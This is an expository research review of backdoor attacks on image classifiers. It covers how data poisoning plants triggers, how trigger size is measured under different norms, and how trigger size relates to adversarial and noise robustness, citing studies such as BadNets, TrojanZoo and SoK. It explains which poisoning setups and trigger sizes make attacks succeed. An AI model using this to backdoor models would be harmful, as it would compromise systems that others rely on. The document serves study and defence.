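# Backdoor trigger size and adversarial robustness in neural networks

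## Backdoors, triggers and what robustness means

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that stays hidden until the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, and many of the triggers are tiny. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one, a white square of 3×3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. The square covers 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels. The attacker wants the network to classify images as usual when the square is absent, but to label every image that contains it as class 0, "airplane".

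If a nine-pixel trigger can make a network classify any picture as an airplane, every picture may already lie close to a change of classification. Other small disturbances, adversarial or random, might then change the network's answer too. On this view, the smaller the trigger, the more fragile the network. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "small" and "fragile" mean, and researchers use both words in several ways.

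### How a classifier decides, and how a backdoor gets in

The network takes a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel) and outputs ten raw scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

The margin is the score of the winning class minus the score of a rival. If "bird" scores 9 and "airplane" scores 3, the margin over airplane is 6. Changing the picture changes the margin. The inputs where the top two classes tie make up the decision boundary, and the classifier's answer changes when the picture crosses it.

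How near the boundary lies depends on the margin and on how fast the margin can shrink. The gradient measures the speed: it lists, for each of the 3,072 input values, the rate at which the margin changes when that value alone changes. With M for the margin and δ for a small change to the picture x,

M(x + δ) ≈ M(x) + ∇M(x)·δ

If the margin is 6 and the gradient has length 3, the boundary is about 2 units away in the steepest direction, provided the gradient stays roughly constant along the way. The gradient may change in a deep network, so this is only a local estimate. The argument that small triggers make networks fragile is about the margin and the gradient.

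Training sets the network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers depart from the correct labels. The attacker can exploit this without touching the training algorithm. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, pick a random share of the training images, add the trigger to copies of them, label the copies as the attacker wishes and train on the mixture. The network then minimises the sum of two losses:

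Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), c) over the poisoned ones

Here f is the network, ℓ the loss, y the correct label, T(x) the image with the trigger added and c the target class. The first sum keeps the network accurate on ordinary images, so that its owner doesn't notice the backdoor. The second trains the network to classify triggered images as c. Neither sum includes inputs between a clean image and its triggered copy, so the training data don't determine how the network behaves on them.

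Gu and colleagues picture a backdoored network as two networks side by side. One classifies the image, the other only detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first. An attacker who cannot change the architecture has to find a single set of weights that does both jobs.

Attackers differ in how much they control. Gu and colleagues consider a dishonest company that trains the network for a customer. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker with much less control, who adds a few examples to the training data and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also relabels the triggered images as the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images already in that class, so there are no wrong labels for an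 inspector to find.

The usual measure of a working backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class. This rate needs a baseline because a clean model can also score above zero. If a test set has ten equally common classes, including the target class, a clean model that ignored the trigger and classified every picture correctly would still score 10%, because a tenth of the pictures belong to the target class. Researchers also report accuracy on clean inputs, since a backdoor that ruined the network's normal performance would be easy to notice. Chen and colleagues add a third measure, the success rate with a wrong trigger, which should be zero. This is useful here because a network that assigns pictures with any odd patch to the target class has a cruder fault than one with a backdoor tied to a single pattern.

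### Writing the trigger down

A patch trigger overwrites a few pixels and leaves the others alone. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

T(x) = (1−m)⊙x + m⊙t

where t is the trigger pattern, m is a mask with a 1 wherever the pattern goes and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Where the mask is 1 the picture takes its value from t; elsewhere it keeps its own.

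A whole-image trigger changes the entire picture slightly, for instance by mixing in a faint second image. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty drawing, and the blending formula is

T(x) = (1−α)x + αt

with α between 0 and 1 as the opacity of the added image. At α = 0.2 each value in the result is four fifths original and one fifth Hello Kitty.

The two formulas are special cases of T(x) = (1−αm)⊙x + αm⊙t, which Chen and colleagues effectively use when they blend half-transparent glasses onto faces. Two properties of the trigger can vary: the mask size, which is the number of pixels that m covers, and the trigger intensity, which is how strongly the trigger alters each of those pixels. Their attacker can also use a lower intensity in the poisoned training images, which somebody might inspect, than in the images that later activate the backdoor.

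A warping trigger bends the image slightly by moving its existing pixels along a smooth field of small shifts, without adding a pattern. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) draws random shifts for a coarse grid of points, interpolates the rest, and applies the same field to every image. The size of this kind of trigger is hard to define because a half-pixel shift does nothing to a patch of uniform blue sky but changes the edge of a wing a lot.

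### Three meanings of "small"

A trigger can be small because it touches few pixels, because it touches them faintly, or because the triggered image ends up close to the original. The third property is displacement, the size of δ = T(x) − x, and it has no single value until someone chooses a norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into one length. Three norms recur:

- L0 counts the values that changed, however much they changed. (It is not strictly a norm, but the name has stuck.)
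- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest single change, however many others there are.

A trigger's L2 length is at most its L∞ size multiplied by the square root of its L0 count, so a trigger that is small in only one of these two respects can still have a large L2 length.

In the clearest case, Gu and colleagues backdoored a classifier of handwritten digits with one bright pixel, placed in a corner that is dark in every clean image. This trigger is the smallest possible in L0 because it changes only one pixel, but it is about the largest possible in L∞ because that pixel goes from black to bright. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) describes triggers at the other extreme. One of its methods hides the trigger in the last binary digit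 of the colour values, which changes a value by at most one step out of 255. Such a trigger is tiny in L∞ but can be large in L0, since the changes can spread across the whole image.

With values scaled from 0 to 1, simple arithmetic gives the largest displacement each trigger can cause:

| Trigger | L0 (values changed) | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel, 28×28 greyscale image | 1 of 784 | 1 | 1 |
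| 3×3 white patch, 32×32 colour image | 27 of 3,072 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Whole-image blend at α = 0.2, same image size | 3,072 of 3,072 | 0.2 | 11.1 |
| Last binary digit of every value, same image size | 3,072 of 3,072 | 0.004 | 0.2 |

The blend is fainter than the patch at every pixel the patch covers, but it can move the image twice as far in L2 distance. Which trigger is smaller therefore depends on the norm. These figures are upper bounds, because displacement depends on the image as well as the trigger. For example, a white patch on a snowy corner changes almost nothing.

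Published trigger sizes can be hard to compare even when they describe only the mask, because they use different units. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) lists some patch attacks with triggers of one or four pixels and others with triggers measured as a share of the image, from 0.1% to 25%. The same 3×3 square fills 0.9% of a 32×32 image and 0.2% of a 64×64 one. Invisibility is a separate property that depends on human vision. Li and colleagues measure it with perceptual similarity scores, which need not agree with any of the three norms.

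### Four meanings of "robust"

A network is adversarially robust at a clean input x, within a budget ε, if no perturbation of size ε or less changes its prediction. This is a worst-case standard, so one bad direction among thousands is enough to fail it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered in such a direction. It differs from a triggered input in where the weakness comes from. As Li and colleagues put it, the adversarial attacker leaves the model as it is and searches for a weakness, while the backdoor attacker retrains the model to create one.

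A tester who sees a patch cause strong misclassification may have found either a backdoor trigger or an adversarial example. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, describes this ambiguity as a persistent nuisance. To keep the two apart, the programme's test team tried to make its backdoored models as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable.

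Noise robustness means that a network's answer survives most random perturbations of a given size. In high dimensions, this is a much weaker requirement than adversarial robustness. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies some distance from the picture. An adversary can push straight towards it, but random noise is spread over all 3,072 directions, so typically only about 1/55 of its length points towards the boundary (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). The noise therefore has to be about 55 times as long as the adversary's push to reach the boundary, and a network can withstand heavy random noise but still be fooled by a small adversarial perturbation.

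Trigger robustness is how well a backdoor trigger still works after the image containing it has been compressed, resized or otherwise disturbed. High trigger robustness helps the attacker. Nguyen and Tran, for example, displayed their warped images on a screen and photographed them to test whether the trigger would still work.

Poisoning resistance is a property of a training method, and only indirectly of the trained network. It is high when poisoned data fail to plant a working backdoor. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate after training. Gao and colleagues call it "backdoor robustness". Abad, Tajalli and colleagues mean the same thing when they call one network architecture more robust than others.

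Because "robustness" has four meanings, some findings sound more contradictory than they are. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes several earlier studies as observing that models made robust to certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. This describes a gain in adversarial robustness and a possible loss of poisoning resistance, and the definitions allow one to rise while the other falls.

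The meaning of "robust" sometimes shifts within a single paper. Abad, Franch and colleagues define a trigger as a change that moves the input only a short distance, then assume that both the clean and the triggered input are robust. Under the worst-case meaning, this assumption could not hold for a working trigger shorter than the budget, because the step from x to T(x) would be a small perturbation that changes the answer. They avoid this problem by requiring only that most perturbations leave the answer unchanged, which they say would be impossible in a low-dimensional space but is unremarkable in a high-dimensional one. Their assumption therefore covers noise robustness and trigger robustness, but leaves open whether the network is adversarially robust.

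### The standard attack

Trying every perturbation is out of the question, so researchers usually estimate adversarial robustness by attacking the network and counting how often it holds. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both testing and defence. A recent paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), still describes it as the standard benchmark. In its L∞ form each step is

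xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + a · sign ∇ℓ(xₖ, y) )

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, then moves every colour value by a fixed amount a in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result exceeds the budget, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest allowed picture. The attacker repeats these steps, often restarting from several random points. The method is called projected gradient descent, although it raises the loss. This basic version succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A targeted version instead lowers the loss for one chosen class. This matters for backdoors because the chosen class can be the backdoor's own target.

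A common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in L∞, so each colour value may change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Abad, Franch and colleagues use this budget with 20 iterations of size 2/255, enough for the search to cross the allowed region and change direction. Gao and colleagues train against budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 in L∞, and from 64/255 to 512/255 in L2. A successful PGD attack proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed one is only weaker evidence that it is robust. Mądry and colleagues argue that other gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better than PGD, but they concede that PGD may miss isolated worse perturbations.

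A trigger hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values is well within the 8/255 limit, so wherever it works, it is also an adversarial perturbation. The white 3×3 patch can change a pixel value by the full range, about 32 times that limit. So a network could in principle withstand every perturbation of up to 8/255 and still classify every picture with a white square in the corner as an airplane.

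## The argument that a small trigger makes a network fragile

Suppose a small trigger moves almost every image into the target class. The network's answer changes somewhere between the original image and the triggered one, so the original is at least as close to a decision boundary as it is to the triggered image. The network's scores also have to change fast enough to reverse the answer within that distance. A smaller trigger therefore means a closer boundary and a steeper change in the scores. It seems to follow that other small disturbances will easily push the network into a wrong answer too.

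*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives an early version of this argument. In its example, three classes, A, B and C, lie along a line. In a clean network, an image from B or C has to move along the line to reach A. A backdoor with target class A adds another dimension, the presence of the trigger, and a small move in that dimension takes any image from B or C into A. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) relates small triggers to a high Lipschitz constant, a measure of how steeply a network's output can change, and notes that robust networks tend to have a low one.

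### The distance bound and the slope bound

Suppose the network correctly classifies an image x that doesn't belong to the target class. Let r be the distance, in any norm, between x and its triggered copy T(x). If the trigger works, applying it perturbs x by r and changes the classification. The smallest perturbation that changes the classification therefore can't be larger than r, so x lies within r of a decision boundary. This argument holds for any classifier.

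The argument holds for an individual image only if the trigger works on that image. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Abad and colleagues built on ResNet-18, a common image architecture, the 3×3 patch had an attack success rate of 97%, but the warping trigger reached only 60%. If a trigger always stays within an adversary's budget and works on 97% of the images outside the target class, at most 3% of those images can be robust at that budget.

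The slope bound needs the scores as well. Let a be the margin of the correct class over the target class at x, and let b be the target class's lead at T(x). Between the two points the margin falls from a to −b. With r measured in L2,

average slope along the straight path = (a + b) / r

and somewhere on the path the gradient must be at least that long.

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, give the definition that turns this into a statement about a neighbourhood. For a starting input x₀ and a set X of inputs around it, the local Lipschitz constant is the largest value of

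‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖

over all x in X. If f is the margin and X includes the triggered image, the constant is at least (a + b)/r. If X stops short of the triggered image, the bound gives no information about it.

The inequality also limits the attacker. If the margin's local Lipschitz constant is guaranteed to be at most 1 across the whole region a trigger might reach, turning a margin of 5 into a lead of 5 for the target class requires a displacement of at least 10. A white 3×3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image can supply at most 5.2. Changing the prediction without that lead would require a displacement of only 5, which the patch could just manage. Such guarantees are hard to get because exact Lipschitz constants are infeasible to compute for large networks, so Avant and Morgansen compute upper bounds instead.

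A steep slope makes a network fragile only if it is steep relative to the margin. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every slope ten times steeper, but it also makes every margin ten times larger, and no decision boundary moves.

### A linear example

In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the argument applies fully. Let the margin be M(x) = w·x + k, where w is a list of weights, one per channel value, and k is a constant. Channel values run from 0 to 1. The trigger has to lower the margin by 10, from +5 on the clean image to −5 on the triggered image. Suppose it changes each channel value it covers by 0.5, a plausible average for a bright patch on a mid-toned image.

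A 3×3 colour patch covers 27 channel values, so its L2 displacement is 0.5 × √27, or about 2.6. The weight vector must then have a length of at least 10/2.6, or about 3.8. This minimum applies when the vector points exactly along the trigger, so a model that also has to recognise objects such as birds and lorries will need a longer one.

Now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 to every channel value. The noise changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the image crosses the boundary with probability

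P = Φ(−5 / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results for the patch, for a single pixel and for a trigger with a displacement of only 0.1.

| Trigger | L2 displacement | Slope needed | Distance from clean image to boundary | Chance that noise crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 colour patch | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.3 | negligible |
| One pixel | 0.87 | 11.5 | 0.43 | about 7×10⁻⁶ |
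| Displacement of 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.05 | about 31% |

The noise in this example has a total length of about 5.5, twice that of the patch, but it almost never moves the image across the boundary that the patch crosses. A single-pixel trigger makes the model three times as steep, but the noise still crosses the boundary only about seven times in a million. Only the last trigger makes the model fragile. An attacker could build one by changing about 650 of the 3,072 channel values by one step out of 255, which nobody would see.

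The ranking is different for an L∞ adversary. With a budget of 8/255, the best attack moves every channel value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight, so the margin falls by 8/255 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 20 for both the patch (27 weights of 0.74) and the single pixel (3 weights of 6.7), so the attack lowers the margin by about 0.6, far short of the 5 required. For the trigger that changes 650 values by one step each, the weights sum to 2,550 and the margin falls by 80.

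Shrinking the mask from nine pixels to one makes the linear model more fragile in L2 but not in L∞. Fading the trigger makes the model more fragile in both norms.

### Where the steep part lies

A deep network can be steeper in some places than in others. The slope bound guarantees a steep stretch somewhere between the clean image and the triggered one, but that stretch can begin well away from the clean image.

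A single extra unit is enough to show this. Let S be the sum of the 27 channel values in the corner where the patch goes, so that a white square gives S = 27. Suppose the margin stays at 5 until S exceeds 26 and then falls by 10 for each further unit:

M = 5 − 10 · max(0, S − 26)

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of deep networks. A white square gives a margin of −5, just as before. For an image whose corner is mid-grey (S = 13.5), the trigger's displacement is still 2.6 and the average slope is still 3.8, but the gradient at the clean image is zero and the boundary is 2.5 away instead of 1.3. An adversary with a budget of 8/255 can raise S by less than 1, too little to switch the unit on. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 would need to deviate by 25 standard deviations to reach the boundary.

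The steepest part of the path is now at its end. Over the last 0.19 of the distance, the gradient has length 52. The boundary is 0.1 from the triggered image, and the same noise would break the trigger about one time in six. Xu and colleagues describe this effect, writing that a larger local Lipschitz constant means steeper output around triggered points and a smaller radius within which the trigger works. In this example, the network's fragility is poor trigger robustness, which is a problem for the attacker.

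If the path from the clean image to the triggered image crosses the boundary once, the distances from the crossing to the two images add up to r. The attacker can therefore move the crossing away from one image only by moving it closer to the other. In the patch example, a crossing halfway along leaves 1.3 on each side, which is ample protection against this noise. With a displacement of 0.1, it leaves only 0.05 on each side, and no other placement would protect both images better.

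The example shows what a network could do, but measurements of real networks are needed to determine whether training finds such a solution. The toy version misclassifies any clean image with a pure white corner. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors whose trigger check is far harder to detect than a brightness threshold.

### How close the boundary already was

Knowing that every image lies within r of a decision boundary is informative only if images lie farther than r from the boundaries of clean networks, and often they don't. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) reports that images "often lie very close to the decision boundary" of ordinary deep networks.

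The bound may add little for a single-pixel trigger. The largest change to one colour pixel, from black to white, has an L2 length of √3, or 1.73, so the backdoor guarantees a boundary within that distance. Networks trained without special protection usually fail against perturbations of up to 8/255 per channel value, which have an L2 length of at most 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74. Their images therefore typically have a boundary within 1.74 even without a backdoor.

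If planting the backdoor leaves the other boundaries where they were, the distance to the nearest boundary is the smaller of the old distance and the distance to the new boundary in the trigger's direction. If a clean network has a boundary 0.3 away from an image, a pixel trigger with a displacement of 0.87 doesn't guarantee a closer one, but a trigger with a displacement of 0.1 does. Abad and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on backdoored networks rarely ended in the target class, which is consistent with some other boundary being nearer for most images.

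An adversarial example usually depends on the image, while a backdoor trigger sends images of many classes to one target class. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the smallest change that sends all images into the target class with the smallest change that sends them all into some other class. They expect the second to be much larger, because the attacker wants a small trigger to avoid notice, but they prove nothing about its size. According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), *Neural Cleanse* and similar detectors rely on an unstated intuition that the patches that fool clean networks are large relative to the image, while backdoor triggers are small.

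The intuition that a small trigger makes a network fragile is about the size of the mask needed for a single pattern to work on all images. It can be right even when the L2 bound is uninformative. A clean network may need a patch covering a quarter of the image to make it classify every image as "airplane", and still have a decision boundary very close to each individual image. Adding a nine-pixel trigger would then make the network far more vulnerable to small patches without making it measurably less robust to an ordinary adversary.

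### Why random noise rarely finds the boundary

Even if the boundary has moved closer, the change may not matter for random noise. Fawzi and colleagues showed that a flat boundary is typically about √d times as far away in a random direction as at its nearest point, where d is the number of input values. The factor of about 55 between random and adversarial perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image is one case of this result.

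This explains the noise column in the linear example. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, but it typically moves an input only 5.5/55, or 0.1, towards the boundary. The distance to the boundary should therefore be compared with σ, not with the noise's full length. A boundary 1.3 away is 13 standard deviations off, while one 0.05 away is only half a standard deviation off. A trigger can remove a network's noise robustness only if its displacement is about as small as the noise on a single channel value.

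Fawzi and colleagues also studied perturbations that are partly random and partly adversarial. They picked m random directions and let an adversary find the worst perturbation using only those. The factor then drops from √d to √(d/m). With 30 directions out of 3,072, it is about 10 instead of 55, so an adversary who controls 1% of the directions is much more dangerous than pure noise.

They tested the formula on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each, with m ranging from d/100 to d. On average, the measured distances were within 10% of the prediction. That range excludes pure noise (m = 1), but *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived the same √d scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise on linear classifiers and found that the predictions also held for deep image classifiers.

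Neither set of tests involved backdoored networks, and the proof covers curved boundaries only if their curvature is small. With m = 1 and d = 3,072, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be at least 15,000 times the image's distance from it. This condition could easily fail near a backdoor, because the region that the trigger reaches may be narrow and sharply bent. The effect on noise robustness would depend on which way the boundary bends. Random noise will miss a thin spike pointing at the image even more often than it would miss a flat boundary, but less noise is needed to reach a region that wraps around the image. The theorem alone doesn't show which of these shapes a backdoor produces.

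### A small trigger in a robust network

Abad and colleagues rely on this gap between random and worst-case perturbations when they assume that a clean image and its triggered copy, at most a short distance ε₁ away, are both robust. In symbols, for perturbations δ of size at most ε,

P( f(x + δ) = y ) ≥ 1 − η

P( f(T(x) + δ) = c ) ≥ 1 − η

where y is the correct class, c is the target class and η is small.

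The two conditions can both hold even if ε₁ is no larger than ε, because both allow a small share η of exceptions, and the trigger's own displacement, T(x) − x, can be among them. The conditions appear to conflict because adding this displacement to the clean image produces the target class, and subtracting it from the triggered image restores the correct class.

That share can be much smaller in higher dimensions. In a simple case, a flat boundary lies halfway between the clean and the triggered image, and perturbations of the clean image are drawn uniformly from all those no longer than the trigger. If the images were points on a line, 25% of the perturbations would cross the boundary. The share would be 20% in a plane, 16% in three dimensions, and below one in 10¹⁹⁰ in 3,072 dimensions. Even if the perturbations could be ten times as long as the trigger, only about 0.3% would cross in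 3,072 dimensions.

The high-dimensional argument therefore shows that a network can be extremely reliable under random noise and still have a short trigger, without contradiction. But Abad and colleagues motivate their assumption with disturbances such as JPEG compression and resizing, which aren't random directions. Compression systematically discards fine detail, which may erase a faint trigger or leave a white square almost intact. Abad and colleagues deliberately leave the distance measure open, because a realistic disturbance can be small by one measure and large by another. The high-dimensional argument doesn't show that a given trigger will survive conversion to a given file format.

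### Directions that clean images never use

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) analyse a case where a steep slope does not hurt performance on clean data. Their basic example is a two-class linear classifier whose inputs have d coordinates, but whose clean inputs all lie in a subspace of s dimensions, where s is smaller than d. The one-pixel trigger on handwritten digits is similar. The corner pixel is dark in every clean digit, so its weight is multiplied by zero until the attacker brightens the pixel.

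In Manoj and Blum's construction, the attacker takes inputs from the other class, adds a fixed vector η at right angles to the clean subspace, and labels the results as the target class. They prove that, given enough clean and poisoned examples, a learner that minimises training errors will very probably learn a working backdoor. One classifier that fits both the clean and poisoned examples keeps the correct weights and adds a weight in a direction the clean data doesn't use. This weight is large enough for the trigger to shift the score by 2R, where R is the largest score of any clean training input. It leaves the scores of clean inputs unchanged and moves triggered inputs into the target class.

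The theorem sets no minimum length for η. If the attacker halves the trigger, the extra weight doubles, as the slope bound requires. With R = 5 and a trigger of length 0.1, the added slope is 100, the same as in the last row of the table above. Clean accuracy is still perfect, so a tester who used only natural images would never notice the added slope. But the slope fully amplifies noise in the unused direction, and with σ = 0.1 that noise would flip about 31% of images with a margin of 5. The backdoor would cause no flips if the noise were confined to the clean subspace.

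The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused, because only about √(s/d) of a random vector's length falls inside the clean subspace, or roughly 10% if s is 30 and d is 3,072. Manoj and Blum show that a random vector of length 1 makes a working trigger with high probability if d is at least on the order of s·log(s/δ)/γ². Here γ is the minimum distance between the clean data and the correct classifier's boundary, and δ is the tolerated chance of failure.

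They generalise the idea of unused directions as "memorization capacity". Roughly, this is the number of separate sets, all outside the clean data, that a classifier can label in any way while classifying the clean data correctly. A backdoor exists if triggers can reach at least one such set; otherwise, the attack is impossible. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates both results, along with the extension that a capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once. A linear classifier with d − s unused directions has a capacity of at least d − s.

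The capacity can also be zero. If the clean data fill a solid convex region and the classifier can only draw a flat boundary through the origin, any change to the boundary misclassifies some clean data, so no trigger of any size will work. More flexible classifiers can be backdoored even when the clean data use every direction. For example, if clean inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 and the classifier can switch its answer more often than the true labels do, two extra switches are enough to mislabel a sliver so thin that clean inputs almost never land in it. The ReLU unit that responds only to a nearly white corner relies on the same kind of flexibility.

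Manoj and Blum also prove a result that supports the small-trigger argument. Suppose a linear boundary can separate the clean data with a distance of at least γ on each side. The learner must give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label, using weights of length at most 1/γ. It can do this on the clean data. Suppose an attacker then adds enough poisoned examples with triggers no longer than γ. If the classifier fitted both kinds of data, there would be an input whose score moves from at least 1 for the correct class to at least 1 for the target class when the trigger is added. That is a change of at least 2 over a distance of at most γ, so the weights would need a length of at least 2/γ, twice the limit. The learner therefore can't fit the training set, which is a sign that something is wrong with the data.

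This defence uses the slope bound with a = b = 1. It requires the learner to know γ and strictly limit the slope, and ordinary training of deep networks does neither. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages steep solutions but doesn't rule them out, so the network can still fit a short trigger by becoming steep somewhere.

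## How trigger size affects what a network learns

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found in *Backdoor Learning Curves* that simple classifiers learn large triggers faster than small ones. Deep networks, however, can often learn a trigger of a single pixel. Weight decay and other forms of regularisation, which penalise complicated solutions, also affect how quickly a classifier learns a backdoor. Nearly all experiments on trigger size measure attack success and clean accuracy, so they provide a lot of evidence about poisoning resistance but very little about adversarial or noise robustness.

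### Learning curves and the backdoor slope

Cinà and colleagues train a classifier to minimise

L(clean data, w) + β · L(poisoned data, w) + λ‖w‖²

where w is the list of weights, λ sets the strength of the regularisation, and β sets how much the poisoned examples count. At β = 0 the classifier ignores them, and at β = 1 they count as much as the clean ones. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images, scored against the attacker's label, as β rises from 0 to 1. If the curve drops early, the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples barely count.

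The backdoor slope turns the start of this curve into a single number:

S = −(2/π) · arctan(dL/dβ), taken at β = 0

S lies between −1 and 1. It is 0.5 if the loss initially falls at a rate of 1 per unit of β, and 0.94 if the rate is 10. For simple classifiers, Cinà and colleagues can calculate S from the clean model's derivatives without retraining.

The size comparisons use only convex learners, such as logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs), which are much simpler than deep networks. Each classifier is trained on 1,500 images to separate two classes. For handwritten digits (7 against 1), the input is raw pixels and the patch measures 3×3 or 6×6. For CIFAR-10 (airplane against frog), the input is features extracted by AlexNet, an older image network, and the patch measures 8×8 or 16×16. A third test, on photographs of fish and trucks, uses a whole-image pattern and raises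 the limit on its intensity from 10 to 75.

The larger or more visible trigger made the curve fall faster in all three tests, especially when the classifier was lightly regularised. Strongly regularised classifiers generally learned the backdoor slowly. At some settings, a classifier had high clean accuracy and the backdoor failed, but stronger triggers left fewer such settings.

A linear classifier on raw pixels shows why a larger trigger should be easier to learn. A 6×6 patch has four times as many pixels as a 3×3 patch, so if the pixels are equally bright, its L2 displacement is twice as large. The classifier can then shift the score by the same amount with a weight vector half as long, which incurs a quarter of the L2 penalty. It also learns the larger trigger faster. A gradient step on a triggered image adds a multiple of the trigger to the weights, which raises the score of the next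 triggered image in proportion to the trigger's squared length. That increase is four times as large for the 6×6 patch. Cinà and colleagues report the effect without deriving it this way, and the arithmetic applies less directly to their CIFAR-10 classifiers, which don't take raw pixels as input.

As β rose and linear classifiers learned the backdoor, their weight vectors usually grew longer. When the inputs are pixels, these weights are also the gradient. In an SVM trained on poisoned digits, they became large in the bottom-right corner, where the patch goes, which is the steepening that the slope bound predicts. However, an SVM with a flexible, curved boundary could learn the backdoor without growing more complex, and the results were similar for small and large triggers. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can steepen a simple classifier, but not that a smaller trigger steepens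 it more.

Cinà and colleagues also tested two deep networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, without varying the trigger's size. After ten passes through training data with 5% poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 42% of triggered images in ResNet-18 and 72% in ResNet-50. With 15% poisoned examples, the figures were 88% and 94%. The backdoor slope hardly reflected these differences, since it was above 0.995 in every case when estimated from the smallest change in β.

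### Single-pixel triggers in deep networks

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared eight backdoor attacks on a common platform. On CIFAR-10, enlarging a patch of 20% opacity from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised the success rate of most attacks by less than 10%. The exception was an attack that uses the reflection of another image as its trigger, which gained more than 30%. The researchers limited training so that no attack lowered clean accuracy by more than 3%. This makes the success rates comparable, but it also means that clean accuracy can't show much about the drawbacks of a smaller trigger.

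Opacity had a stronger effect. With a 3×3 patch, most attacks lost success sharply once opacity fell below 40%. On ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the basic patch attack succeeded 90% of the time with an opaque 3×3 patch but only 11% of the time, about chance, with a 7×7 patch at 20% opacity. The 7×7 patch covers five times as many pixels, but it can change the image by at most 2.4 in L2 distance, compared with 5.2 for the smaller patch. Success here therefore tracks the L2 distance rather than the number of pixels covered. An attack that optimises the trigger and the network together still reached 97% with the faint 7×7 patch, so the network can learn a backdoor of that size and opacity even if the basic attack fails to plant one.

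Pang and colleagues then reduced the trigger to a single opaque pixel and allowed a clean accuracy loss of up to 5%. Most attacks worked about as well as they had with larger patches, often succeeding more than 95% of the time. This is less surprising given that one opaque colour pixel can displace an image by up to 1.73, the same maximum as a 5×5 patch at 20% opacity, which covers 25 times as many pixels.

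Pang and colleagues conclude that backdoored networks often have a universal single-pixel perturbation, a change to one pixel that works on images in general, and that clean networks don't. This new weakness fits the idea that a backdoor shrinks the mask needed to fool a network on every image. But the finding concerns one particular pixel change, and the experiment didn't test whether other small perturbations had become more effective.

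The pattern's shape matters too. Scattering the same number of pixels at random, instead of arranging them in a 3×3 square, raised the basic attack's success rate from 72% to 98%. The success rates of two other attacks fell slightly, from 100% to 98% and 95%.

These results are consistent with the learning curves because a small trigger can be slower to learn and still work by the end of training. Cinà and colleagues measured how readily a restricted classifier begins to learn a trigger, while Pang and colleagues measured how well triggers work in flexible networks after training that the attacker controls.

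### When a few more pixels decide the outcome

Trigger size mattered much more in the 2023 study *SoK*, in which Abad, Tajalli and colleagues trained roughly ten thousand backdoored networks. They varied the size of a square patch (4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side), its position and colour, and the share of poisoned training images, from 0.5% to 2%. They tested four image-network architectures on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the 200-class TinyImageNet.

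Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size contributes more to a backdoor attack's success than the poisoning rate does. In one CIFAR-10 setting with 1% poisoning, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's side length raised the attack success rate on a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. In another setting, the rate on GoogLeNet rose from about 10% to more than 80%. On handwritten digits, the rate on AlexNet stayed near 10% with the two smaller patches but reached up to 80% with the largest. With a large patch, poisoning more images often made almost no difference.

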